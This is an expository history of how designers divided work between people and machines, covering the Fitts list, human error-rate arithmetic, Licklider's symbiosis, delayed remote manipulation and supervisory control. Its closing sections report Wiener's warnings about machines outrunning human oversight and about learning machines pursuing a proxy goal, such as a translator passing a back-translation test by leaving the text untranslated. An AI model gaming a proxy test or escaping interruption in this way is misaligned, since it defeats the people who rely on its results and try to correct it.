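De Winter and Dodou (2011) explain in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that the list, read literally, amounts to a rule to automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. The psychologists who wrote the list did not apply it so simply. They thought people were poor at watching automatic equipment, so they distrusted the second of the four systems. They also noted that railways had long relied on people to keep trains moving and mainly on automatic signals to prevent collisions. They wanted something similar for aircraft, with equipment that would prevent anyone from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. In this scheme, a person and a machine would both deal with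 the same aircraft, and the machine would prevent the person's worst mistakes.

The group also hedged the list heavily. They wrote that they could not foresee what machines engineers might build. They thought that any given budget probably had one best mixture of people and machines, but they did not try to work it out. They gave examples of problems that a comparison of abilities would miss. Many control centres had installed new flight-tracking boards that stopped assistants from seeing what the controller was doing, so assistants no longer learned the job by watching, and the government faced having to open special schools. A pilot who always uses automatic landing equipment may lose the skill of landing by hand. Automatic equipment also needs people to maintain and calibrate it, so some human error moves from operation to maintenance.

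In the foreword, the committee's chairman, Morris Viteles, quotes a more basic reservation from a reviewer, T. Gordon. Gordon observed that what a person does is not always simply a function of the information coming in, and he warned human engineers against "exclusive use of the 'machine' model". Viteles took this to mean that morale, motivation and supervision would still need research of their own. The group's first research objective was to find out how well people and machines perform the critical functions of air traffic control, since there were few rules for dividing the work between them.

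### From a list to a procedure

Design offices could not wait for that research, so in the early 1960s their handbooks turned the comparison into a series of steps. The U.S. Navy's *Human Factors Design Standards for the Fleet Ballistic Missile Weapon System* (1963) sets out these steps in detail. Contractors had to consider it in every new design for the later Polaris submarines.

The designer begins with the mission and lists the functions it requires and the speed and accuracy each one needs. Some allocations follow directly from these requirements. The submarine had to fire its missiles faster than a person could process the information, so firing had to be automatic. Checking the equipment beforehand was less urgent, and a more manual method allowed simpler and more reliable test gear. For the remaining functions, the designer makes a trial allocation, judges it against criteria such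 as accuracy, weight, cost and training time, and revises it.

Next, the designer draws the sequence of operations as a diagram. Different symbols stand for receiving information, deciding and acting, and double lines mark whatever a machine does. The handbook's example compares two ways of avoiding a collision at sea. In one, the officer of the watch plots the other ship's course by hand. In the other, a computer tracks the ship and sounds an alarm, and the officer tries out a new course on the computer before ordering it. Drawing both on the same time scale shows how long each method takes and where mistakes can occur. The diagram also guides the next stage of design, since a machine needs a display wherever it passes information to a person and a control wherever a person acts on it.

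Selection and training logically come last in the procedure but have to start early. *Human Engineering*, a guide for designers from the same period, explains how the US Air Force learned this. New weapon systems were not ready on time because there were no trained crews to run them, and the manufacturers' experts had to stay on to keep the equipment working. The Air Force then required contractors to develop the crew alongside the hardware. Starting with the first rough design, contractors had to describe each task, estimate how many people it needed and with what skills, plan the training, build the simulators, write the manuals, and finally test the equipment with typical Air Force personnel.

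Textbooks taught much the same sequence. Robert Gagné's edited volume *Psychological Principles in System Development* (1962) follows a system from the definition of its human functions to the selection and training of its crew. Chapanis wrote a short introduction for students, *Man-Machine Engineering* (1965). The procedure soon spread beyond weapons. In *Human Engineering in the Design of Instructional Systems* (1964), Mayer applied it to teaching for the US Air Force. She proposed calling students and teachers "operators" who turn inputs into outputs, because designers who used the older words were tempted merely to automate the old methods. Her steps were to define the functions, allocate them, and design the operators' tasks, then the displays and controls.

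The U.S. Navy handbook recognizes that the allocation step is weak. It notes that allocation would be fairly easy if relative ability were all that mattered, but that a system seldom needs the best component for each job. If a sailor is already on board and can do a task well enough, giving it to the sailor may be cheaper than building a machine that would do it better. This departs considerably from a literal reading of the Fitts list, because the choice depends on who is good enough and at what cost, rather than on who is better. To compare people and machines on several criteria at once, the handbook offers a table that scores each from one to three on matters such as speed and adaptability. The handbook states that these scores are arbitrary.

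The list changed as people copied it. The Navy's version, taken mainly from a 1961 report by Alan Swain and Joseph Wohl, has fourteen human advantages and ten machine advantages. Both it and the list in *Human Engineering* include the ability to keep working when overloaded among the human strengths. In 1951 this had been a guess. Fitts had heard that automatic telephone exchanges sometimes broke down completely in disasters, when human switchboard operators would have got at least some calls through. He called any general rule on the point highly problematical and asked for research to test it. A handbook published twelve years later listed this strength without his warning.

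A more serious problem was that the procedure gave operators the work whose reliability psychologists could least predict. *Human Engineering* offers the general rule that a person should do any part of a task the designer cannot specify in advance, since it will call for interpretation and judgment. The field had many good recommendations about knobs and dials, but Chapanis says in *Engineering Psychology* that it had the fewest principles to offer designers on interpreting data and making decisions.

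### Multiplying error rates

Engineers already had a way to predict the reliability of equipment. If a device works only when all its parts work, and the parts fail independently, the chance that the device works is the product of the chances for the parts. If an operator is also a component, the same calculation should cover the operator. For a task with n steps, where pᵢ is the chance of an error on step i:

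P(no error) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose a technician has to carry out fifty steps to prepare a missile and gets each step right 999 times in a thousand. The chance of a flawless run is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 0.951, so about one run in twenty will contain at least one mistake. To make 99 runs in 100 flawless, the technician would have to reduce errors to about one in 5,000 on each step. Removing ten of the steps would raise the chance of a flawless run from 0.951 to 0.961 without any improvement in the technician. Designers therefore have a good reason to simplify a procedure before they blame the people who follow it.

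*An Index of Electronic Equipment Operability* (Payne and Altman, 1962), a January 1962 report from the American Institute for Research in Pittsburgh, describes a method developed for the US Army to estimate how quickly and reliably people can operate equipment. An evaluator breaks the operation into small steps, such as reading a dial or turning a knob. A companion volume, the Data Store, gives estimates of how reliably and how quickly people perform such steps with controls and displays of different designs. The evaluator combines these estimates into a predicted time and reliability for the whole operation, so a designer can compare two control panels before anyone builds them.

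Swain, a psychologist at the Sandia Corporation, developed a fuller method there in the early 1960s. Sandia designed nuclear weapons, which had to be extremely reliable and which nobody could test fully in the field, so an unnoticed mistake in assembly might stay in a weapon for years. His Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, or THERP, starts from the system failures that matter and works back to the human actions that could cause them. The analyst estimates two numbers for each action: the chance p that the person makes the error, and the chance F that the error, once made, leads to the failure. If the person performs the action n times, the chance of at least one failure from this source is

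Q = 1 − (1 − F·p)ⁿ

The analyst combines the results for all the actions, sees which contribute most to the total, and proposes changes to the equipment or the procedure. The analyst then repeats the calculation with the new design.

A worked example in the U.S. Navy handbook shows what such sums could do and how far they depended on the numbers put in. In an imaginary system, an operator has to read some signals correctly and then respond correctly. The example gives each of these a reliability of 0.95. The system works only under favourable conditions, which hold 90 per cent of the time, and three stretches of equipment each have a reliability of 0.99. The whole system then has a reliability of

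0.99 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.788

Replacing the operator with an automatic switch of reliability 0.99 raises the system's total reliability to 0.864. The alternative is to keep the operator and add a component that lets the system work under unfavourable conditions too, so the operator no longer has to tell them from favourable ones. According to the handbook, this design has a reliability of 0.904 even though the added component is rather unreliable, and automation is therefore considerably less effective.

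The conclusion does not follow from the handbook's own figures. Even if the operator in the third design reads the signals perfectly, the chance of responding correctly is still 0.95, so the total is at most 0.876. The third design is still the best, but by about one percentage point instead of four. The result also depends heavily on the operator figures, which are illustrative. If the operator's two reliabilities were 0.99 instead of 0.95, the original system would reach 0.856, and replacing the operator would gain almost nothing.

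### What the multiplication assumes

The simple product treats every error as final, but people notice and correct many of their own mistakes. If the technician with fifty steps catches four errors in five before they do any harm, the rate of harmful errors falls to one in 5,000 per step, and the chance of a successful run rises from 0.951 to 0.990. Swain's factor F can represent this if the analyst knows how often people catch each kind of error. That rate is usually harder to find than the rate at which they make the error, because an error that someone corrects at once tends to leave no record.

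The product is also accurate only if an error rate measured in one place holds in another. Small differences matter because the formula compounds them. If the true error rate is three in a thousand instead of one, the chance of completing fifty steps without an error falls from 0.951 to 0.861. Low rates are also hard to measure. To be reasonably sure that people make a certain error less than once in a thousand attempts, a researcher needs to watch about 3,000 attempts without seeing an error. Meister and Mills noted in *Development of a Human Performance Reliability Data System* that the institute's Data Store, which analysts used most, rested on only 164 studies. That is a small base for figures meant to cover the whole range of controls and displays and to predict how technicians perform when they are tired or working in bad weather.

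*Human Engineering* describes putting numbers on human reliability as "extremely difficult and possibly impractical". It advises designers instead to rank tasks by complexity, look for conditions that make errors more likely, such as haste, cold or poor lighting, and score each possible error from 0, for no effect, to 3, for the loss of a person or equipment. This method doesn't predict error rates, but it keeps much of the practical use of a prediction, because a designer can often see which step needs attention without knowing whether people get it wrong once in 500 attempts or once in 2,000.

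The assumption that errors are independent is the most troublesome, and its effect depends on how the task is arranged. Errors tend to cluster because the same fatigue or misunderstanding affects several steps. When any error spoils the result, multiplying the success rates of the steps therefore gives too low a chance of success. In the extreme case, where the technician gets either all fifty steps right or all fifty wrong, the chance of a flawless run is 0.999, not 0.951.

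When one person checks another's work, assuming that their errors are independent is dangerous. Suppose a technician leaves a valve in the wrong position once in a hundred times, and a colleague checking the valve would miss the fault once in a hundred times. If the errors are independent, the fault goes uncorrected once in 10,000 times. But the colleague may trust the technician, or may have learned the job from the same faulty manual, and then both errors will occur together much more often.

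Swain tried to correct for this by adjusting the second error rate. In a later handbook for nuclear power plants, he and H. E. Guttmann defined five levels of dependence. The formulas give the chance of a second error once the first has happened, where p is the chance of the second error when the two are independent. The last two columns apply the formulas to the valve, where p is 0.01.

| Dependence | Chance of the second error after the first | For the valve | Chance of both errors |
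|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.06 | 6 in 10,000 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.15 | 15 in 10,000 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.505 | about 50 in 10,000 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 100 in 10,000 |

Each formula is a weighted average of the independent case and guaranteed failure, with weights that Swain and Guttmann chose by judgment. The analyst also has to judge which level of dependence fits, based on how closely the two actions follow each other, whether the same person does both, and how much one person relies on the other. Moving from zero to high dependence makes the double error fifty times more likely. The correction is an improvement because the analyst has to ask why a check might fail. But the final probability may depend more on the analyst's choice of level than on all the measured error rates.

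Error rates also have a limit that better data would not remove. The Navy handbook describes people and machines alike as almost completely "programmed", people by written procedures, training and experience, and likens human drives and motives to a machine's power supply. On this view, an error is a random fault, like the failure of a valve in a radio. But a technician may decide to skip a check because it has never found anything wrong, and how often this happens depends on supervision, workload and what the technician believes about the check. If any of those things change, last year's rate of skipped checks gives little guidance about next year's. Gordon had this kind of case in mind in 1951.

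### Doubts among the people who did the work

Swain and Wohl, whose 1961 report supplied the Navy's list, did not think such lists solved the problem of allocation. They reviewed how designers decided what to automate in test equipment and concluded: "There is no adequate systematic methodology in existence for allocating functions". They thought this lack was probably the central problem of their field, and judged that ten years of research and practice had brought the field no closer to its goal than Fitts's report had in 1951. The Navy handbook, published two years after their report, lists Wohl in its acknowledgments, and its section on evaluating an allocation warns that only general advice is possible.

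Specialists also disagreed about what makes a good allocation. According to Mayer, some wanted to keep the operator's job simple, to reduce errors and leave the person free to make decisions. Others wanted to make full use of people's adaptability and accept some minor errors. She suspected that both sides were asking the wrong question, since nobody had established when each policy works best. More data on error rates would not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about how much minor errors matter.

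Chapanis took the argument further in a 1965 paper, *On the allocation of functions between men and machines*. He had helped write the original list, but he now argued that its comparison changes with technology and cost. Each new machine can move a function from one column to the other, so designers have to keep revisiting their allocations. To see how cost matters, suppose a clerk makes one error in every thousand entries, a machine makes one in every ten thousand, and an office handles 100,000 entries a year. The machine would prevent 90 errors a year. Whether the office should buy it depends on what an error costs, what the machine costs and what the clerk earns, none of which appears in a list of abilities.

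The third influence in Chapanis's account, social values, is the hardest to fit into the procedure. A country with many people out of work may reasonably keep a job that a country short of labour would automate, even if the machine performs equally well in both. De Winter and Dodou cite Chapanis's paper among the works that showed how much the Fitts list leaves out, though they argue that a simple theory has to leave things out and that this one has lasted for good reasons. The 1951 group had also mentioned technology and cost, but as matters to set beside the comparison between people and machines. Chapanis thought they could change its outcome, so a designer had to consider them before deciding who should do what. Nehemiah Jordan had gone further in 1963 and rejected the comparison altogether.

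## People and computers as partners with different jobs

Jordan, a psychologist, wanted the designers of automated systems to ask how a person and a machine could each make the other more useful. Jordan thought that more data comparing people with machines would not help, because which of them was better was the wrong question. Car designers, for example, do not ask whether the engine or the driver is better at travelling.

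His 1963 argument was that a designer can compare a person with a machine only on a scale that fits both, such as speed or accuracy. Engineers specify machines in the same terms, so once someone has described a human ability on such a scale, engineers know what a machine must do to match it and will eventually build one. Comparison therefore always ends up favouring replacement, and the human column of a list like Fitts's keeps only the abilities that nobody has yet managed to specify.

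Jordan saw a difference in kind between people, who are flexible but inconsistent, and machines, which are consistent but inflexible. He concluded that the two complement each other, and that a designer who ranks one above the other will miss the best use of both.

Dividing work between a person and a machine can produce fewer mistakes than giving it all to either one. Suppose an office handles 10,000 claims a month, 50 of them of an unforeseen kind. A machine gets every ordinary claim right and every unforeseen one wrong, making 50 mistakes. A clerk gets one in a hundred ordinary claims wrong and one in five unforeseen ones, making about 110 mistakes. A manager who compares these totals would replace the clerk with the machine. But if the machine handles the ordinary claims and passes the other 50 to the clerk, only ten mistakes remain.

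The clerk in this arrangement sees 50 claims a month instead of 10,000. If lack of practice cuts the clerk's success rate from four in five to one in five, mistakes rise from ten to 40 a month, and most of the advantage is lost. Jordan's last step addresses this danger by requiring the designer to provide work that keeps people motivated and practised. Machines need only power and maintenance, but people do a job well only while it keeps them in that state. The U.S. Navy handbook had compared human motives to a machine's power supply. For Jordan, motivation depended partly on the job itself, which made it the designer's responsibility.

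The first step of the argument is too strong. Fitts's group could measure how faint a light the eye detects without knowing how to build an eye, and a person can still cost less than a machine. The argument may also undermine its own conclusion. If a researcher can measure flexibility, for instance by counting how many of the 50 odd claims someone settles, then engineers may eventually build it too, and people and machines would complement each other only until then.

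### Licklider's symbiosis

Three years before Jordan, *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) described a partnership of this sort and accepted that it might not last. J. C. R. Licklider was a psychologist at Bolt Beranek and Newman, where Baron and Kleinman later developed their model of the pilot. He took the word "symbiosis" from biology. The fig tree, for example, depends on an insect to pollinate it, and the insect's larva feeds inside the fig, so neither species can survive without the other.

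Licklider saw no such partnership in the systems of his day. In older systems, machines only extended the operator's arm or eye. In some newer systems, engineers had automated whatever they could and left the rest to people, who were "there more to help than to be helped". A designer who applied the Fitts list literally would get roughly the same result.

Licklider wanted computers to help people while they were still working out what their problem was. A computer of 1960 followed a procedure in which a programmer had foreseen every alternative, and it stopped when anything else came up. It was also slow to use. Licklider imagined an officer trying to direct a battle with one. The officer would formulate the problem one day and see a programmer the next. The following week, the computer would take five minutes to assemble the program and 47 seconds to calculate the answer, which would arrive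 as twenty feet of paper covered in numbers, long after the battle was over.

To find out how useful such help might be, Licklider looked for a study of how technical people spend their working hours. He found none, so in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to keep track of his own. He spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once, he had to compare six sets of measurements of how well listeners understand speech in noise, but no two experimenters had defined the ratio of speech to noise the same way. He spent several hours on calculations to make the figures comparable, and then saw what he needed in a few seconds. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose problems according to whether the clerical work was feasible.

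Licklider's record of his own work put preparation at about 85% of his thinking time. If a computer had done all the preparation instantly, he could have got through nearly seven times as much work (1/0.15 is about 6.7). If it had only halved the preparation, he could have done 1.7 times as much. These estimates depend on one man's record of himself, which was rough because detailed record-keeping was becoming his main activity. They also assume that preparation contributes nothing to the thinking, but someone who plots a graph by hand may notice an odd point that he would miss on a finished chart. The record was a good reason to build such a computer and try it, but poor evidence of how much the computer would help.

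Licklider proposed that people would set the goals, "at least in the early years". They would also suggest hypotheses, ask questions, choose the criteria and judge the results. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test it against data, run simulations and draw the graphs. It would also do some diagnosis and pattern recognition, though he expected it to be clearly second to people there.

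People would also deal with very unlikely events, which matter because there are so many of them. If a system can go wrong in a thousand independent ways, each with a chance of one in 10,000 on a given day, the chance that at least one occurs that day is

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

So the operator can expect a "very unlikely" event about every ten days.

Like the Fitts list, much of this compares people with machines. Licklider called people "noisy, narrow-band devices" with many channels working at once, and computers fast, accurate and single-minded. Unlike a designer allocating functions, he used these differences to work out how the two might fit together. He expected their contributions to blend. If a person and a computer each found the same precedent and arrived at the same course of action, nobody could say which of them had made the decision.

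### What stood in the way

Licklider listed five obstacles. A large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit idle while one person thought, so many users would have to share it. He pictured "thinking centers" within ten or fifteen years, joined to one another and to their users by communication lines. Memory was a second obstacle. Storing much of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, at the prices of the time, billions of dollars, and he expected books to remain in use.

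The computer also had to find things in its memory without searching from end to end. Licklider favoured Edward Fredkin's "trie", which stores a word as a path through a branching structure, one letter at a time. Words that begin with the same letters share the first part of the path, and a user who has forgotten how a name ends can see which names start with the letters they remember.

Most computers offered their users nothing better than an electric typewriter. Licklider wanted a desk surface on which the person and the computer could both write and draw. He also discussed speech, partly because a general could not leave his work to learn to type. He reported that several organisations would gladly undertake to build a recogniser for 2,000 spoken words in five years.

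Licklider thought the difference between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to a partnership between people and computers. People usually tell each other what to achieve and how to know when they have achieved it, but programmers had to tell a computer each step. In his words, "instructions directed to computers specify courses". He saw two ways to let people give computers goals instead. Researchers could write programs that worked out their own steps, which had so far succeeded only as demonstrations. Or they could prepare a stock of routines for the operator to call up by name, in whatever order the situation required. He thought the second approach was simpler and that people had neglected it.

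Licklider thought the partnership might not last, because machines might in time outdo the brain at most of what people then considered their own. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. That left perhaps five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". Jordan's complementarity follows from what people and machines are, so a designer can rely on it permanently. In Licklider's version, a good division of labour eventually stops being good, and a designer cannot work out from a range of 10 to 500 years when to review it.

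### Changing the person's methods as well

Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, worked on a similar partnership but defined it more broadly. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force, Engelbart (1962) treated a person and the tools, concepts and methods that person uses as a single system. He began by examining how people become as effective as they are, expecting to find places to improve. In *A Conceptual Framework for the Augmentation of Man's Intellect* (1963), he described the aim as helping a person to approach a complex situation, understand it and derive solutions, and he counted both faster and better understanding as gains.

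Licklider took his way of working as given and used a record of his time to identify the parts a computer could take over. Engelbart thought the way of working could itself be redesigned. A writer who can rearrange a draft on a screen may type faster, but she may also start writing before she has a plan and find one by moving paragraphs around. Engelbart's view is more ambitious and harder to test, because timing people on the old task won't measure any gain from working differently.

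### Moving and waiting

The most careful early tests of this partnership took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Thomas Sheridan and his doctoral student William Ferrell studied remote manipulators, mechanical hands that a person works from a distance. Nuclear laboratories already used them, and engineers hoped to use them on the sea floor and the moon. A signal sent to the moon and back through a relay satellite takes five to six seconds, so the operator would see the result of each movement only after that delay.

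Under the crossover model, if a signal delay of 3.2 seconds were added to a pilot's own delay of 0.14 seconds, the pilot would have to respond about 1/24 as strongly to keep the same margin against oscillation. Some engineers had concluded, reasonably enough, that nobody could do delicate work through such a delay.

*Remote Manipulative Control with Transmission Delay* (Sheridan and Ferrell, 1963) describes an experiment in which operators picked up a small block with a remote hand that moved in two directions and could grasp, with delays from zero to 3.2 seconds. They managed the task, and under certain conditions the experimenters could predict how long it took from measurements that did not depend on the delay. According to Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, most operators coped by making a movement, waiting to see its result, and then making the next one,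 without being prompted to do so. Because they did not correct while the picture was out of date, their corrections could not build up into an oscillation.

This "move-and-wait" strategy makes the cost of a delay easy to work out. In simplified form, if a task takes t₀ seconds without a delay and requires N waits, then with a delay of d seconds it takes

t ≈ t₀ + N·(d + r)

where r is the short time the operator needs to react after each wait. Precision determines N. Ferrell found that the number of waits rose in a straight line with the logarithm of the distance moved divided by the permitted error. Each halving of the permitted error therefore adds about the same number of waits, and each wait costs more as the delay grows.

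Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, tested whether this held for a manipulator that moved almost as freely as a human arm and hand. Three operators watched the remote hand on television. Black delayed the picture by 3.5 seconds by running one tape at 7.5 inches a second through two video recorders with their heads 26.25 inches apart. The operators stacked blocks, moved a peg from hole to hole, and fitted a plate over a peg, each in an easier and a harder version. Black varied the starting positions to stop them memorising the movements, and played white noise through their earphones to hide the sound of the motors.

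All three operators moved and waited without being told to. With the delay, the tasks took about ten times as long, and the average time rose almost in a straight line with the number of waits. The delay affected final positioning most. With the plate, the size of the hole made a clear difference only when the picture was delayed. The operators also had trouble keeping still during a wait, when even breathing could move the control, so Black recommended a brake to hold it.

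### Giving the remote machine a goal

Under the formula, a designer can save time by shortening each wait or by reducing the number of waits. Nobody can shorten a signal's trip to the moon and back, so only the second is possible. Ferrell and Sheridan (1967), in *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, proposed to do this with a computer at the far end. The operator gives it a short-range goal, such as grasping a block. The computer uses touch sensors to detect at once whether the fingers have met the block, and it makes the small corrections itself. The operator then looks at the outcome and sets the next goal. This arrangement is called supervisory control because the person chooses the goals and watches while the computer closes the fast control loop.

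The operator's instructions have become goals, as Licklider had hoped. Whitney (1968) took the idea further in *State Space Models of Remote Manipulation Tasks*. He described a task as a set of possible arrangements of the hand and the objects, so that the operator could specify the desired one and leave the computer to find the steps.

*A Computer Simulation Experiment of Supervisory Control of Remote Manipulation* (McCandlish, 1967), an MIT study for the US Air Force, simulated a simple manipulation task on a computer screen. The operator had to put a block in a narrow hole with a pair of fingers, using two knobs to set the fingers' speed. At first the operators worked entirely by hand. Three people, including McCandlish himself, were tested with delays of 0, 3.2, 8 and 12.8 seconds, and their completion times rose roughly linearly with the delay. One operator's average rose from 90 seconds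 to 260. Experienced operators moved and then waited. A newcomer who tried to steer a heavy block continuously through a 3.2-second delay produced the oscillation that the theory predicts.

McCandlish then wrote three subroutines. One grasped and lifted the block, another lowered it and searched for the hole, and the third set it down and let go. The operator started each with a switch and could stop it at any time. While a subroutine ran, the knobs had no effect. Two operators, D.B. and K.C., used the subroutines with no delay and with the longest delay, completing at least ten runs in each condition.

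| Operator and delay | Time by hand | Time with all subroutines | Commands by hand | Commands with all subroutines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.B., none | 90 s | 140 s | 20.0 | 18.7 |
| D.B., 12.8 s | 210 s | 207 s | 30.3 | 20.5 |
| K.C., none | 91 s | 129 s | 22.0 | 17.1 |
| K.C., 12.8 s | 230 s | 286 s | 24.2 | 16.4 |

With the long delay, both operators gave about a third fewer commands using the subroutines than by hand, found the task much easier and seemed less strained. But D.B. took about the same time either way, and K.C. took nearly a minute longer with the subroutines. Without a delay, the subroutines slowed both operators by roughly half, which irritated them.

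McCandlish had expected the subroutines to save time by removing waits, but the operators still waited to see that a subroutine was doing what they had intended. One wait lasted 12.8 seconds, so the extra time the delay caused amounts to roughly nine waits for D.B. by hand and five with the subroutines, and about eleven and twelve for K.C. D.B. saved about four waits, but the subroutines added 49 seconds to his time even without a delay. At that rate, they would save him time only if the delay exceeded about 12 seconds. K.C. saved no waits, so the subroutines would not have saved him time at any delay.

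This is a small experiment. McCandlish told the operators to use as few commands as they could and not to hurry, so the drop in commands is a fair test of what they were trying to do, while the times are a weaker one. The subroutines were also slow and fairly crude. A better computer could have made supervisory control faster, so the results do not count against the idea in general. They do show that operators can still want to check the fast loop after a computer takes it over.

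Richer instructions would have created their own difficulty. McCandlish quotes an earlier writer's paradox that the closer a formal input language comes to ordinary speech, the harder people must work to fit what they mean to what the system accepts. His own operators at first thought they only had to press switches, but they still had to judge distances and times. They needed more training to supervise than to work by hand.

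### How to tell whether the partnership helps

Jordan and Licklider explain what a person contributes to a system, but neither gives a test for whether that contribution is still worth having. McCandlish's results show how much the answer can depend on the measure. His operators and their subroutines performed well together at the long delay when measured by the number of commands, but not when measured by time, and the number of failed runs showed no significant difference.

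Asking the operators would not have settled it either. Once D.B. had got used to the subroutines, he objected to working through the long delay without them. He did so anyway and averaged 210 seconds by hand, compared with 260 in his earlier session, probably because of practice. He was now about as fast without the subroutines as with them. His preference may still be a good reason to keep them, since reducing strain matters, especially over a long shift, but engineers had expected them to make the work faster.

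The experiment also left out the computer working alone. McCandlish noted that the task was simple enough to program from start to finish, but that doing so would have produced no significant results, because he wanted to study how operators and computers interact. That was sensible for his purpose. It means, though, that the operators were in the loop because the experiment required them, and nobody learned whether they improved on what the computer could have done without them. (Later experiments on people working with AI do make this comparison.)

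Even with that condition added, ten runs of a predictable task would have been an unfair test of the operator. The simulated blocks were rectangular, did not slip and hardly ever broke, and McCandlish pointed out that real objects are harder to handle. Jordan and Licklider both valued people for handling what the designer had not foreseen. If such an event happens once in a thousand runs, the chance of seeing it in ten is about one per cent. A designer who tests the partnership only on ordinary runs will therefore tend to find that the person adds little, and may have to wait years to learn whether keeping the person for rare events was right.

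## Limits of speed and variety on human control of machines

Keeping a human operator in a system to handle rare events helps only if the operator can do something useful when one happens. Even with a working stop switch, the operator may find out too late that the machine needs stopping, or may have too few ways to respond to what has gone wrong. Wiener (1960) described the first problem in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby had stated the second as a simple law in 1956.

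### Finding out too late

Wiener's article in *Science* grew out of a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959. He attacked a popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. Many people inferred that a machine's owner can always step in and change what it does, so they dismissed warnings about machines.

He began with speed. He granted that people can probably come to understand any machine they build eventually, but this may take them years. The machine may finish its work before then simply because it is faster than they are, even if it is no cleverer, so their criticism "may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". He compared this to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react and stop it.

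What counts is how fast the machine works compared with how fast news of its work reaches someone. Wiener imagined a bottle factory running at maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. If the factory makes r bottles a day that nobody buys, and the owner finds out after d days, then

unsold stock = r·d

At 10,000 bottles a day, a delay of 180 days leaves the manufacturer with 1.8 million bottles. Doubling the speed of the machinery also doubles the loss, unless the news reaches him in half the time.

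The crossover model gives a limit for an owner who keeps adjusting production. Stock accumulates much as a K/s machine accumulates stick position, so the same formula applies. The phase margin falls to zero when τωc reaches π/2, and at that frequency one full swing lasts 2π/ωc, or 4τ. An owner whose figures are six months old therefore can't smooth out swings in demand that last less than about two years. If he reacts strongly enough to try, his corrections will make the stock swing.

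Wiener's next premise, that human action is itself a feedback process, explains why late information does so much damage. People who can change a machine's course also need information to decide when to do so. Wiener compared paralysis, in which a patient cannot move his muscles, with locomotor ataxia, in which the muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient cannot stand up because he has no reliable sense of where his limbs are. Similarly, the owner of a fast machine may have a working switch but learn too late when to use it.

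Some arithmetic makes the point more exact. Suppose a machine goes disastrously wrong in one run in a thousand, and nothing tells the operator which run it will be. If the operator stops one run in ten at random, this prevents a tenth of the disasters and throws away a tenth of the good work. Stopping half the runs prevents half the disasters and wastes half the work. The switch does better than this only when something distinguishes the bad runs from the good ones while there is still time to act. (Later experiments measured how much time people need to take over.)

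Wiener worried most about nuclear war. Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, describes how missiles changed the decision to attack. A president who sent bombers had two or three hours to call them back before they passed the point of no return. With missiles, he had a few minutes to decide and could not recall them after launch.

### Machines that learn

Wiener thought that learning machines made the lack of information worse. His main example was a program for playing checkers (draughts) that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. The program gave each legal move a score and chose the highest. Wiener, in *God and Golem, Inc*, his book of 1964, explained the method with three quantities:

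score = a·(command of the board) + b·(mobility) + c·(number of pieces)

The program also used its past games to adjust the weights a, b and c, favouring positions that had led to wins. Wiener's illustrative weights were 10, 3 and 2 in one case and 9, 4 and 4 in another. If one move would give values of 4, 1 and 1 on the three quantities and another would give 3, 2 and 3, their scores under the first set of weights are 45 and 42, so the program plays the first move. Under the second set they are 44 and 47, so it plays the second. The programmer chose the quantities and the rule for adjusting the weights, but the weights themselves, and therefore the moves, depended on the program's past games.

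According to Wiener, such a program could beat the person who had written it after 10 to 20 hours of play, and he concluded that these machines "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers. This is too strong, since Samuel could still switch off a program that beat him. Wiener's more careful claim is that the designer and operator no longer understand many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. This hardly matters in a board game, where both players can see who has won. But when the machine's moves have consequences outside the game, people who do not know what a move is for have little chance of foreseeing those consequences in time to prevent them.

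A machine could not learn to fight a nuclear war from experience, because getting enough experience would probably wipe out humanity, so it would have to learn from war games. Wiener warned that if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might "win a nominal victory on points" and sacrifice everything else, including the country's survival.

Wiener therefore concluded that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interrupt, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it". As long as someone can see what is happening and step in, a rough statement of the purpose is enough, because that person can supply whatever it left out. Otherwise, the designer has to get everything right at the start. Wiener had held this view for at least a decade. In a 1949 newspaper essay that Freethink's *AI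 doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes, he predicted that machines would do what people asked and "not what we ought to ask them to do".

### The handle and the critic

In the 1964 book, Wiener wrote that normally "the feedback goes through us" and people can turn back in time. He said he would have hated to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle he could use to take over if he was heading for a tree. The handle is useful because the rider can see the tree and has time to turn, but it would not have helped the owner of the bottle factory.

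Wiener also considered failsafe devices, which make a machine fail harmlessly. For example, a pump that breaks down by emptying itself is better than one that explodes. He thought such devices necessary but not sufficient, because an engineer can only make a failure harmless if somebody has already thought of it.

Wiener's most practical suggestion was to bring in a human critic early. A translating machine could offer several versions of each sentence and let an expert choose. A medical machine could pick out signs for the doctor to consider without completing the diagnosis. The expert then sees intermediate steps that would otherwise stay hidden inside a learning machine. Waiting for the critic slows the machine, which Wiener accepted for translation. He expected the expert to get through considerably more work, but still to be needed.

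Translation also shows how hard it is to do without the critic. Wiener proposed a partial test in which one machine translates an English text into Danish, a second translates it back, and a reader checks that the result matches the original. He called the test necessary but not sufficient. Two machines that left every word in English would pass it. A learning machine that had only this test to go by might well settle on that solution, which a Danish reader would reject immediately.

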